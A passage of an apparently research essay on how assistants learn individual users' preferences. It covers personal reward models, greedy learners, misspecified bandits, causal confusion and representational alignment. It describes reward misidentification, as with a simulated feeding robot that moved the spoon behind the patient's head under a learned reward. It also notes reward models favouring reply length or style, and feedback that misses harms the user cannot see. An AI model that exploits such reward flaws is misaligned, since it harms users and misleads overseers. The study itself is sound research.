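Other methods need between three and fifty answers. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model predicted users' choices between chatbot replies with 60% accuracy when given one earlier choice per user, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 comparisons per new user on a dataset of summaries.

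The number of shared dimensions also matters. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) fit weights on shared preference directions for simulated robots. With 30 questions, their method was at least 78% accurate on two tasks at predicting the preferences of users unlike any in its training data. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted one particular job done. With training data that did not identify who had given which answer, accuracy fell from 90% with two possible jobs to 72% with four.

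On data from real people, personal weights often improve predictions only slightly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods with a single model of the average user. On PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, the average-user model predicted new users' choices 60.2% of the time and the paper's own method 61.6%. For summaries, the figures were 60.4% and 62.4%. With few answers, personal weights can be estimated so badly that predictions are better without them. Among very diverse synthetic users, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues reached 94.4% for users in its training data but 81.1% for new ones, below the average-user model's 90.5%.

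Lee and colleagues try to prevent this by estimating a range of plausible weights for each user. When a user has given few answers, or answers that conflict, the range is wide and the model makes less confident predictions. On PRISM, this reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy by 68% compared with the average-user model. For an assistant that acts on its predictions, this may matter more than the 1.4-point gain in accuracy, since better confidence estimates would help it decide when to ask.

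Results from simulated users also need some caution. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised replies, and that the stronger language models used as judges did about as well. Even trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. A large gain in such a judge's ratings could therefore be a much smaller gain in users' own ratings.

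Some systems may not need to ask the user anything. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) has a language model write many candidate replies and uses the user's existing history to train a small network to choose among them. The method matched others that fit personal weights from labelled comparisons, but it needed no such comparisons. The network's training target was the overlap between a candidate and what the user had written. This suits an assistant that drafts text in the user's voice, but a record of how someone writes may be little help in predicting whether they want a letter forwarded.

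### When a greedy learner is enough

The methods above mostly learn the shared attributes in advance. A deployed system could also learn them while serving its users, and Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when it can do this without deliberate exploration. Kang studies a greedy learner, which always fits the model that best explains the choices so far and favours the replies that model scores highest. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, this learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to log T.

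Users are diverse enough if, between them, they care about every shared attribute that could change which reply is best. If hardly anyone cares about humour, the system learns almost nothing from their choices about how to score it, and may misjudge requests where humour determines the best reply. One user's strong tastes can therefore improve the service for everyone else. The theorem assumes a fixed set of users with stable preferences, a true reward that the model can represent, and a clear gap between the best reply and the next best for every request.

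This result is compatible with the earlier finding that a greedy learner can settle on a decoy, because Kang's learner still draws the replies it shows at random, with better-scoring ones more likely, and so never entirely stops trying replies it considers inferior. However, its regret counts only the reply it ranks highest, not the replies users see while it learns. In Kang's simulation with ten users, mistakes in the top-ranked reply became rare after the early rounds, but the system kept showing users randomly drawn replies for all 400,000 rounds. If some of those replies were harmful, the total harm could keep growing while the regret stayed bounded.

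## Why the learner acts on a wrong model until it converges

An assistant that generalises over attributes needs fewer judgements from its user, but it applies each wrong conclusion to more actions. Suppose two of the household assistant's ten yes/no questions are whether an action sends a photo and whether the recipient is family. The assistant sends a holiday photo to the user's grandmother, and the user is delighted. The user cares about keeping in touch with family and has no particular interest in photos, but the assistant attributes the approval to the photo.

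To keep the arithmetic simple, yes counts as 1 and no as 0 here, so a weight affects only the actions that have its attribute. The wrong weight on "photo" affects the scores of 512 of the 1,024 kinds of action. In 256 of them the recipient is family, and the assistant correctly expects thanks but attributes them to the photo. In the other 256 it wrongly expects thanks, for example for sending holiday photos to the landlord or the user's manager. Because it has no weight on "family", it also expects no thanks for another 256 kinds of action, such as sending the grandmother a letter without a photo. An assistant that memorised would have drawn none of these conclusions.

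The harm depends on how soon the user finds out. If the user notices each misdirected photo with probability q, the assistant sends an average of 1/q of them before the first complaint, which is one photo if the user notices every mistake and ten if the user notices one in ten. If the assistant works through 200 contacts before the user next looks at the phone, it sends 200 misdirected photos.

### The argument and the objections to it

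The case for expecting early harm rests on three premises.

1. The assistant has to act before the user's feedback has settled the learned reward.
2. Actions share attributes, so one wrong weight misjudges many actions.
3. The assistant gets feedback mainly on the actions it takes.

If all three hold, a wrong belief can misdirect many actions before corrective feedback arrives. The more widely the assistant generalises, the more actions a single wrong belief can misdirect.

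One objection to the first premise is that the assistant could ask questions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot asks about side effects while it is still learning. The robot knows its task but not what it might damage, so it initially assumes that every action is harmless. It groups similar situations and asks most of its questions about the groups where earlier answers showed it was wrong. In one test world, breaking a vase counts as mild damage on a carpet and severe damage on a hard floor.

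Questions can also give the robot false beliefs. When the robot asks which of two actions is safer and both are safe, the user picks one at random, and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. The method also assumes that the user always answers immediately and accurately. If the problem is that the robot acts too early, asking first is still the natural remedy, provided the user is patient enough to answer.

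The second premise has a different problem. A wrong weight need not lead to a wrong action, because the assistant only has to rank the best action first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example with two actions, worth 20 and 3. The learner's model has one weight, θ, and predicts 3θ for the first action and θ for the second. No θ fits both values. But however often the learner has tried each action, the best-fitting θ lies between 3 and 6.7, so the model always ranks the first action higher.

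The model still ranks the two actions correctly if they are worth 20 and 18, even though the best θ leaves an error of 8.5 points, over four times the difference between their values. If they are worth 18 and 20, the same model still prefers the first action, and the user loses 2 points in every round.

This suggests choosing attributes whose errors do not change the ranking, but whether they change it depends on the user's true scores, which the assistant has yet to learn. Generalising also spreads corrections, so one complaint about the landlord's photo can correct the scores of all 256 kinds of action that send photos outside the family.

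As for the third premise, feedback on chosen actions may be enough for a greedy learner if its options vary enough between rounds. Slivkins and colleagues show that this variation can be very small, as long as it affects every attribute of every option. Small variation slows learning, though. In earlier results they cite, the bound on regret is proportional to √T/σ, where σ is the size of the random variation, so variation ten times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

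Varied situations do not correct a learner's error about an option it never tries. Slivkins and colleagues also describe a case in which one option has an attribute that no other option ever has. Suppose that only one of the assistant's options is ever a video call, and that it wrongly estimates that the user hates video calls. It can serve the user through a thousand varied days without making one, and nothing that happens on those days will correct that estimate. Varying the assistant's actions, or collecting feedback on actions it has not taken, can correct the error.

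The risk therefore arises when the assistant acts without asking, the wrong weight changes its choice, and its usual choices do not expose the error. All three conditions hold in a small example from Li and colleagues.

### The traveller on the middle road

In this example, the traveller can work out the cost of one road from the costs of others. Three routes lead to the destination. Each includes four roads with attributes (1, 1, 1), and the routes differ only in their remaining roads. A road's cost is the weighted sum of its attributes. The traveller does not know the true weights, which are (1, 2, 0).

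| Route | Remaining roads | True cost | Cost with guessed weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 1) twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |

Li and colleagues give the cost of the bottom route as 15 in one place and 14 in another. The costs of its roads add up to 14.

On the first day the traveller takes the middle route because it has the fewest roads. Each (1, 1, 1) road costs 3 and the (1, 0, 0) road costs 1. From these costs the traveller can work out that the first weight is 1 and the other two add up to 2, but not how the 2 is divided between them. The traveller divides it evenly to get (1, 1, 1), as would a standard fitting method that prefers small weights. With these weights the middle route appears to cost the least. Its actual cost is exactly the 13 they predict, so the traveller keeps taking it forever.

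If the third weight is c, the top route costs 12 + 2c, so it is best whenever c is below one half. The traveller can learn c only by taking the top route, but avoids it because of the guess that c is 1. The guessed weights are a decoy, like the one that kept the assistant from learning about privacy.

The photo case has the same structure. As long as every photo has gone to family and every message to family has contained a photo, the user's approval determines only the sum of the two weights.

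A learner that keeps track of what it knows can avoid this problem. The traveller cannot get (0, 0, 1) by adding or subtracting the attributes of roads already travelled, so the cost of a road with those attributes is unknown. A learner that assumes the best about uncertain routes provisionally treats that road as free, tries the top route on the second day, and then knows all three weights. Assuming the best is reasonable when the worst outcome is a slightly expensive trip, but not when it could be a forwarded medical letter.

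### When no weights are right

The traveller's true weights exist, and one more trip reveals them. Under misspecification there are no true weights to find. Suppose the user wants photos to go to family and documents to go to everyone else, and that the assistant sends nothing but photos and documents. The user then likes two of the four combinations and dislikes the other two:

liked: photo to family, document to others

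disliked: photo to others, document to family

In a weighted sum, the scores of the two liked combinations add up to the same total as the scores of the two disliked ones, because each pair contains "photo" once and "family" once. The assistant therefore cannot give the liked pair a positive total and the disliked pair a negative one, as it would need to do to judge all four correctly. Whatever the weights, it misjudges at least one of the four combinations, which covers 256 kinds of action. More feedback cannot fix this, but an extra attribute for "photo to family" would, if somebody thought to add it.

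Misspecification can also be harmless. Suppose another user objects only to photos sent outside the family, and scores those at −1 and everything else at +1. No weighted sum matches these scores either. The closest one starts at 0.5, subtracts 1 for a photo and adds 1 for a family recipient. It is half a point off for every action, but it gives a negative score only to the photos the user objects to.

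The theory of misspecified linear bandits summarises the problem in one number, ε, the largest error that remains for any action even with the best available weights. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, report that the best general guarantees allow regret of about

d√T + ε√d · T,

ignoring constants and logarithms, for d weights and T rounds. The first term becomes negligible per round as T grows, but the second does not. An earlier lower bound shows that in the worst case no method can avoid a loss proportional to εT. With an ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

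The factor √d in the second term means that the loss per round can be larger than the error in the model. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, trace this factor to extrapolation. Their learner tries a small, well-chosen set of actions, fits the weights to their scores and extrapolates to all the other actions. Small errors in the scores grow when it extrapolates. Without noise, at most 4d log log d + 16 trials are enough to find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For eleven weights and an ε of 0.1, that means about 54 trials instead of 1,024, and a loss of up to 1.14 points.

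A learner that insists on a loss close to ε may have to try about half of all the actions. In the worst case, the attributes are arranged so that the model can nearly fit any situation in which one action is good and all the others are worthless. The scores of the worthless actions then give no hint of where the good one is. Lattimore and colleagues show that for some sets of attributes the number of trials is at least

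½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²),

where δ is the loss that the learner is willing to accept. For eleven weights this is less than two, so the theorem is no threat to the household assistant. For a hundred weights and a δ barely above ε, it is about 118,000.

Systems that only make predictions do not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that a learner's average squared error on cases like those it trained on falls towards a value proportional to ε², with no extra factor for the number of attributes. An assistant, however, chooses the action with the highest predicted score, which favours actions that the model overrates.

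Liu and colleagues think a single ε for all actions is too pessimistic. They allow each action an error of up to a fixed fraction ρ of its shortfall from the best action. If ρ is 0.3 and forwarding a medical letter truly scores 200 points below the best action, the model can misjudge it by 60 points and still place it far down the ranking. Under this condition, they prove that regret grows only as √T, although the permitted ρ shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The condition also requires the model to be exactly right about the best action.

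How useful a wrong model is also depends on whether the learner knows how wrong it might be. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) considers a learner that must find every action within a set distance of the best. If the learner has an upper limit on the model's error, it can widen its margins of uncertainty to match. If it knows only that the model is wrong, the paper reports that it does no better than a learner with no model at all, so the household assistant would again face 1,024 separate cases.

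### Credit for an attribute that came along

Even when a model can represent the correct reward and has plenty of data, it can mistake a feature that merely correlates with the reward for one that determines it. Researchers call this causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 computer-generated comparisons each. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

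| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In almost all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the value of "spoon position minus mouth position" fell as the spoon got closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured lower values, but the value keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Its behaviour averaged 277 points under the learned reward, compared with 124 for the robot trained on the true reward, so the learned reward's scores could not have revealed the error.

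In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant attributes, such as joint angles, that the reward model received. This is a drawback of giving an assistant a long list of attributes in the hope that it includes the important ones. Reward models for language models have a similar weakness, since they can reward a reply for its length or style, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out.

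Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before the robots began to act. They suggest wider coverage and repeated requests for feedback as remedies. An interactive assistant has an advantage because its user can object as soon as the spoon goes past the mouth, but by then the assistant has already confidently made the mistake.

A learner can identify the right reward sooner if people give reasons for their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. After they swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model judged 54% of comparisons correctly, barely better than chance. Its accuracy was only 17% when it worked from camera images, in which colour is more prominent.

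The method adds a short explanation to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the model's internal description of each attempt into a part that matches the explanation and a part that does not, and trains the model to attribute the preference to the matching part. In tests without camera images, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82%. Some of this gain came from training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, but that task raised accuracy only to 60% without explanations. Explanations for a quarter of the comparisons were enough to reach 78%. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised accuracy to 91% with explanations, but only marginally without them.

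In the photo case, "Grandma loves hearing from us" would serve the same purpose. But programs wrote the explanations in these experiments, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from people may be unreliable or costly to obtain. A user who says "lovely photo!", for instance, would strengthen the learner's wrong belief.

The alternative is to separate the attributes by experiment. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes training on answers altered in only one attribute that matters. The household assistant could suggest sending the grandmother a letter without a photo.

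Ordinary use seldom provides such clean comparisons. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) observes that reward models often learn from whatever users happen to ask, and what people ask tends to correlate with what they want. Fully randomising the type of request removed this correlation in the paper's case study, but an assistant cannot randomise the circumstances behind real requests, such as whose birthday it is.

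### Which errors a learner can detect

Undetermined weights are the easiest to detect, because the learner can check before it acts whether earlier judgements determine an action's score. If they don't, it can ask for a judgement, or at least avoid treating its guess as known. With noisy feedback, no score is known exactly, but the learner can still calculate how uncertain each one is.

A learner can detect misspecification when the feedback contradicts every hypothesis it has. If the feedback is free of noise and the bar owner's evenings rule out all 90 explanations for the fights, the true one was not among them. But a real user may answer carelessly or change their mind between answers, and the learner would find it hard to tell either from misspecification.

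Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, developed a test for misspecification that works with a person's corrections. The robot learns the weights of a safety limit. It starts with a box of possible weights, set by a lowest and a highest value for each, and acts on weights near the middle. When it comes too close to what the user considers dangerous, the user pushes it in some direction, such as left or right. The robot ignores the force of the push, discards all the weights inconsistent with its direction, and chooses new weights from the middle of what is left. With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

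If the user's true weights are in the box, the robot gets close to them within a limited number of corrections; otherwise, its estimates move towards the edge. So if an estimate is almost at the edge when the permitted corrections run out, that suggests the box was too small. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the true weights were 0.6 and 1. When both weights could lie between −6 and 2, the robot found them within 17 corrections in each of ten runs. When neither could exceed 0.8, its estimates moved to the edge and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

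The guarantee has conditions that a household may not meet. Corrections must point in the right direction on average and come while the robot is still within the user's limits. The proof also assumes that some weights describe those limits, even if they lie outside the box, so it does not cover a robot that has no attribute for what the user minds. The warning also comes late, because the robot acts on wrong weights throughout the corrections that lead to it.

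Misplaced credit can pass this test. The weight on "photo" is well inside any reasonable box and agrees with all the feedback so far. The assistant can detect the problem only if it still treats both explanations as possible. A photo for the landlord then counts as an unknown, like the top route, and the assistant has a reason to ask before sending it. If the assistant has already settled on "photo", every further picture it sends to the grandmother will seem to confirm that explanation.

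## When the learner and the user disagree about which actions are alike

In the photo example, the user sees the message to the grandmother as keeping in touch with family, like a letter or a phone call to her. The assistant groups it with other photos, including one for the landlord. Both describe the action correctly, but they disagree about what it resembles, and so about what the user's approval implies for other actions.

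Representational alignment is the degree to which a learner and a user agree about which actions are similar. One way to measure it is to have both rate the similarity of every pair of actions, rank the pairs by each set of ratings, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For example, an assistant might send a photo to the grandmother, a letter to the grandmother or a photo to the landlord. The user considers the two messages to the grandmother most alike, then the two photos, then the letter and the landlord's photo. If the assistant ranks the two photos first and the two messages to the grandmother second, its alignment with the user is 0.5.

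Wynn and colleagues tested whether this number predicts how much harm a learner does before it has learned. They released their study in 2023 and published a much extended version at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

### How a wrong similarity becomes a wrong prediction

Their learners generalise by similarity, like the assistant after the candy theft. A learner predicts a new action's score by taking a weighted sum of that action's similarities to the actions already tried. It chooses the weights so that its predictions for the tried actions match the user's scores. Wynn and colleagues show that the prediction error grows as the learner's similarities diverge from the user's. The similarities between tried and untried actions matter most.

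For example, the user might score stealing candy at −1 and walking the neighbour's dog at +1, and the learner must then predict the score for taking the neighbour's car.

| | User's similarities | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and candy theft | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Car and dog walk | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Candy theft and dog walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted score for taking the car | −0.7 | +0.7 | −1.4 |

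Learner A groups the car with the dog because both belong to the neighbour, so it predicts that taking the car will please the user. The user's feedback so far cannot correct this, because the user has not yet judged taking the car. Learner B is wrong only about how similar the two actions it has tried are. Its multipliers still have to reproduce the user's scores of −1 and +1 for those actions, which limits the damage. It overestimates how bad taking the car would be, but it still leaves the car alone.

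### Simulated users

In the first version of the study, each of 100 imaginary actions had a random morality score between −3 and 3. The similarity of two actions was 6 minus the difference between their scores. In each round, the learner chose from ten actions, including at least one of the best, and then received the score of its choice with some noise added. A run ended when the learner picked a best action five times in a row.

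Wynn and colleagues reduced alignment by replacing some of the scores with random numbers and recalculating the similarities, while keeping the rewards the same. Replacing 80 of the 100 scores leaves the similarity unchanged for only 190 of the 4,950 pairs.

The later version covers over 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner. The correlation between alignment and the number of immoral actions was −0.80 for support vector regression, −0.75 for kernel regression and −0.70 for Gaussian process regression. Less aligned learners also took longer to converge. In the first version, which corrupted more of the scores, the same relationships held but no correlation was stronger than 0.69.

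The baseline was a learner that used Thompson sampling and treated every action separately. The learners that generalised did better than the baseline above some level of alignment and worse below it. In the first version, a learner with an alignment of about 0.35 still did clearly better than the baseline.

Two features of the design make these results less impressive than they look. The first is that the similarities come from the scores the learner has to discover. In an uncorrupted matrix, the two least similar actions must be the best and the worst, and the similarities place every other action on the line between them. Someone who noticed this could rank all 100 actions after a single reliable judgement showing which end was good. The learners do not reason like this, but they receive the same information. Building such a matrix for a real user would require already knowing what the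 user wants.

The baseline also gets coarser feedback. The generalising learners receive a numerical score, but the baseline receives only success or failure, with a success probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a learner must distinguish an action worth 3 from one worth 2, with an estimated difference twice its standard error. It must try each action 8 times if it receives scores whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, but about 117 times if it receives only successes and failures. A baseline that received the same scores would make fewer mistakes, so a learner would need higher alignment to beat it. Wynn and colleagues mention preliminary runs with binary rewards for the generalising learners, but do not report the results.

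The first version claims that representational alignment is necessary for value alignment. The baseline is a counterexample, at least in this small world. It uses no similarities between actions and still learns which actions are best, although it does more harm along the way than a well-aligned learner. The simulations support the weaker claim that representational alignment reduces the harm done during learning.

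### Fifty actions that people judged

The experiments with human data avoid the circular similarities. Wynn and colleagues took fifty actions from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. The actions include asking a police officer for directions, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and divorcing your wife because she doesn't clean the house from top to bottom every day. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another two hundred people each scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, such as morality, honesty or enjoyability, with 20 people for each quality.

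The learners' similarity judgements came from twenty language models, either from the models' text embeddings or from asking the models directly. None of the models agreed closely with people. Alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 scored highest. Each learner spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and getting feedback. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

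A choice counted as bad if people had scored it below 50. The table gives the correlation between alignment and the number of bad choices, so a negative number means better-aligned learners made fewer of them.

| Quality to learn | While learning | On the 25 new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | +0.14 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | +0.13 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | +0.22 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | +0.10 | −0.56 |
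| Social status | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | +0.22 |

Alignment helped with nine of the ten qualities on new actions. The theory's more specific prediction also held. For morality, the correlation was stronger when alignment was measured only between tried and new actions (−0.77) than when it was measured only among tried actions (−0.49).

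The results for the learning phase, when early mistakes happen, are much weaker. For four qualities, including morality, better-aligned learners made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners took more actions that scored just below the cutoff of 50 and far fewer that scored near 0. Their average scores were also higher, so the total harm probably fell even though the number of bad choices rose.

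The study may also overstate the significance of its results. It reports almost all of them as highly significant, but a correlation of 0.10 among twenty language models would be indistinguishable from chance. It apparently counts every repeated run as a separate observation, although runs with the same model have the same similarities.

A different experiment gives cleaner evidence because it changes only the similarities. Wynn and colleagues started with each model's similarities and moved them step by step towards the human ones. Performance improved on every measure for every model.

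### Similarity by text length

In a control experiment, one learner used the human similarity ratings, and another treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. While learning morality over 1,000 rounds, the first made about 38 bad choices and the second about 594. On the 25 new actions, the figures were 18 and 438. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based learner made fewer bad choices during learning, 31 against 72, so human similarity ratings are not better for every reward.

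The gap between 38 and 594 shows how much harm an irrelevant sense of similarity can do, but few designers would choose one as irrelevant as text length. The gap is also a poor measure of how many bad choices generalising prevents. If scores are reliable and every round offers at least one acceptable action, a learner that only remembered results would make at most 25 bad choices, one for each action, which is fewer than 38. Remembered results don't help with new actions, so the comparison between 18 and 438 is better evidence for the value of human-like similarity.

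### The average person's similarities

The learners had to match the average of 20 people's scores, and other people gave the similarity ratings, so no learner had to learn what one individual wanted. Difficulty was the only quality for which alignment did not help on new actions, and Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because people differ in what they find hard. A household user may differ from the average in the same way about privacy, or about what counts as borrowing, and alignment may not help there either. The participants were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the averages may not even suit the typical user elsewhere.

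An assistant could ask its own user for similarity ratings, but this would usually take more answers than asking about the actions directly. Rating the similarity of every pair among fifty actions takes 1,225 answers, whereas rating the morality of each action takes fifty, and rating each on all ten qualities takes 500. The household assistant's 1,024 kinds of action form 523,776 pairs. An assistant therefore has to get most of its sense of similarity elsewhere, such as from a language model or earlier users. Wynn and colleagues suggest using alignment with people as a criterion for choosing a model's architecture and training data.

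Language models may already have the relevant knowledge. In another experiment, nine language models played the same game in text. Each saw the actions taken so far with their rewards, and picked the next action from a list of ten. The worst averaged 2.9 immoral choices, and most averaged fewer than one. Alignment still correlated with immoral choices, but only at −0.16. Wynn and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, since the models made almost no mistakes that better alignment could prevent. They attribute it to the models' training on human preferences.

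This result is encouraging for an assistant whose user shares most people's morals. It is less informative about private preferences, such as who may see a medical letter. We would learn little from repeating the test with the stronger models of 2026 unless it used actions that people disagree about.

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reversed the roles by having a machine teach 480 people to sort items into categories, which required them to generalise from its labels. The study suggests that a mismatch can seriously impair learning when the answers are not obvious. A teacher with an alignment of 0.8 that got 40% of its labels wrong produced about the same results as a teacher with an alignment of 0.3 that made no errors. However, the analysis varied the error rate after the fact, and some participants expected particular patterns and did not generalise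 by similarity.

### A user who has not noticed the bike lane

The learners discussed so far at least know which action the user is judging. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that watches a person act and misunderstands what the person has noticed. Suppose someone waiting to cross the road stands in a bike lane without noticing it. An observer who assumes they know about the lane may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

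In the study's main example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of grid mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow, and obstacles with gaps that were easy to miss. They compared two ways of inferring what the walker wanted. The standard method assumes that the walker knows every route. The alternative jointly estimates the walker's preferences and whether the walker has noticed the gaps.

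In the hard case, a walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the gaps, and so could reach it in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred pink, as did 70% of the 100 people who watched the same paths. In the three easier cases, at least 98% of the people were right. The correlation with people's conclusions was 0.97 for the joint method and 0.76 for the standard method, but this is based on only four cases.

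Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring what a person has overlooked:

γ · R / (1 − γ)² · D

R is the largest possible reward in one step, D measures how far the person's picture of the world differs from reality, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is 90D. Total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so two outcomes can differ by at most 20, and the formula is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.22. It shows that the loss can grow quickly when later rewards count heavily, but does not predict how large the loss will be.

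The household assistant could easily make this mistake. If the user drives to the pharmacy every month because they don't know that it delivers, the assistant may wrongly conclude that they enjoy the trip, and become more confident with each month of driving. Telling the user about the delivery service would resolve the question with little effort, but the assistant would first have to suspect that the user has missed something. In the mazes, the researchers had given the joint method the exact features that people might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings contain countless more such features.

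The reverse can happen when the user judges results. The essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that shows somebody pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two about equally. People care about what is really happening, but their feedback depends on what they can see. Similarly, if an assistant filed a bill where the user never looks, the user wouldn't complain, even if they would object if they knew.

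Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values. The maze experiment supports a slightly different view, since its successful method inferred the walker's concepts and preferences together from the same three paths.

### What a low score can hide

Robots face the same problem with objects and movements. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviews over 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks. A person's feedback reflects the features they care about, but the robot interprets it in terms of its own features. If the features differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward.

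Their definition of alignment differs from the one in the fifty-action experiments. It measures how accurately a simple linear formula could recover the person's features from the robot's. It then subtracts a penalty for every dimension the robot uses, because unneeded features make false correlations more likely.

These two definitions can give different results for the same learner. Suppose the household user cares only about whether an action concerns family, and considers two actions alike if they match on that attribute, while the assistant counts all ten attributes equally. The assistant's similarities then correlate with the user's at only about 0.3, roughly the level of the better language models in the fifty-action experiments. The assistant can still learn this user's standard exactly from eleven independent, noise-free judgements by using a weighted sum, because family is one of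 the attributes it records. It could not do this if it had never recorded that attribute. A low similarity score can therefore mean either that the learner needs more feedback or that feedback will not be enough.

Bobu and colleagues conclude that better alignment always takes more human effort, whether people provide more examples, define features by hand or design practice tasks. Some methods try to make this work easier. *What Matters to You?* (2023) defines a robot's alignment by comparisons in which a person would judge which of two image sequences is more like a third. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align what a robot extracts from camera images.

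### Alike for what purpose

All of these measures assume that a person has one stable sense of similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this in 1977. He pointed to evidence that people's similarity judgements depend on context and on the direction of the comparison, so that A can seem more like B than B seems like A (*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, 2026). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that he thought these judgements broke the rules any measure of distance must obey. Wynn and colleagues assumed symmetry and asked about each pair without giving a purpose, so their ratings could not show the effects of context or direction.

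*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) presents a method built around how similarity depends on the user's purpose. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot must later choose among unfamiliar objects. A dish scrubber looks like a paintbrush, and the word "toothbrush" sounds like "paintbrush", but the person would want the modelling clay. If the purpose had been to set aside painting supplies, the clay would have been wrong too.

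In this method, a language model first compares what the person did with what they avoided, and describes the likely purpose. It then matches each new object to a familiar one that serves this purpose, or marks the new object as irrelevant. The robot scores the new situation as if it contained the familiar object, so the learned reward never changes.

In simulation, the robot had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer, with objects drawn from a pool of over 50 that it had not seen before. The method did 7% better than the next best way of judging similarity on two simpler tasks, and 20% better on packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, where the purpose was harder to guess. Judging similarity by appearance or wording did worse even when the researchers picked the cutoff that best suited the test objects. A stricter cutoff excluded both the toothbrush and the clay,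 and a looser one included both.

Amin and colleagues prove that if the reward changes gradually as objects become less similar, replacing new objects with familiar ones changes the robot's score only by a limited amount. But the proof compares two scores from the same learned reward, so it gives no protection if that reward or the inferred purpose is wrong. Amin and colleagues also list as a limitation that the method has no way to hold back when it is unsure of the purpose, so a robot that guesses "art supplies" when the person meant "things for my daughter" will pack the wrong bag.

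### Similarity inside language models

It may be hard for a user to see which actions an assistant built on a language model treats as alike. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on one value at a time, such as a trait from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how this training changed the models' behaviour on 66 values.

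Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best predictions came from the models' internal activity as they applied each value, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer who reads two descriptions and judges them unrelated therefore has little reason to expect that training on one value will leave the other unchanged.

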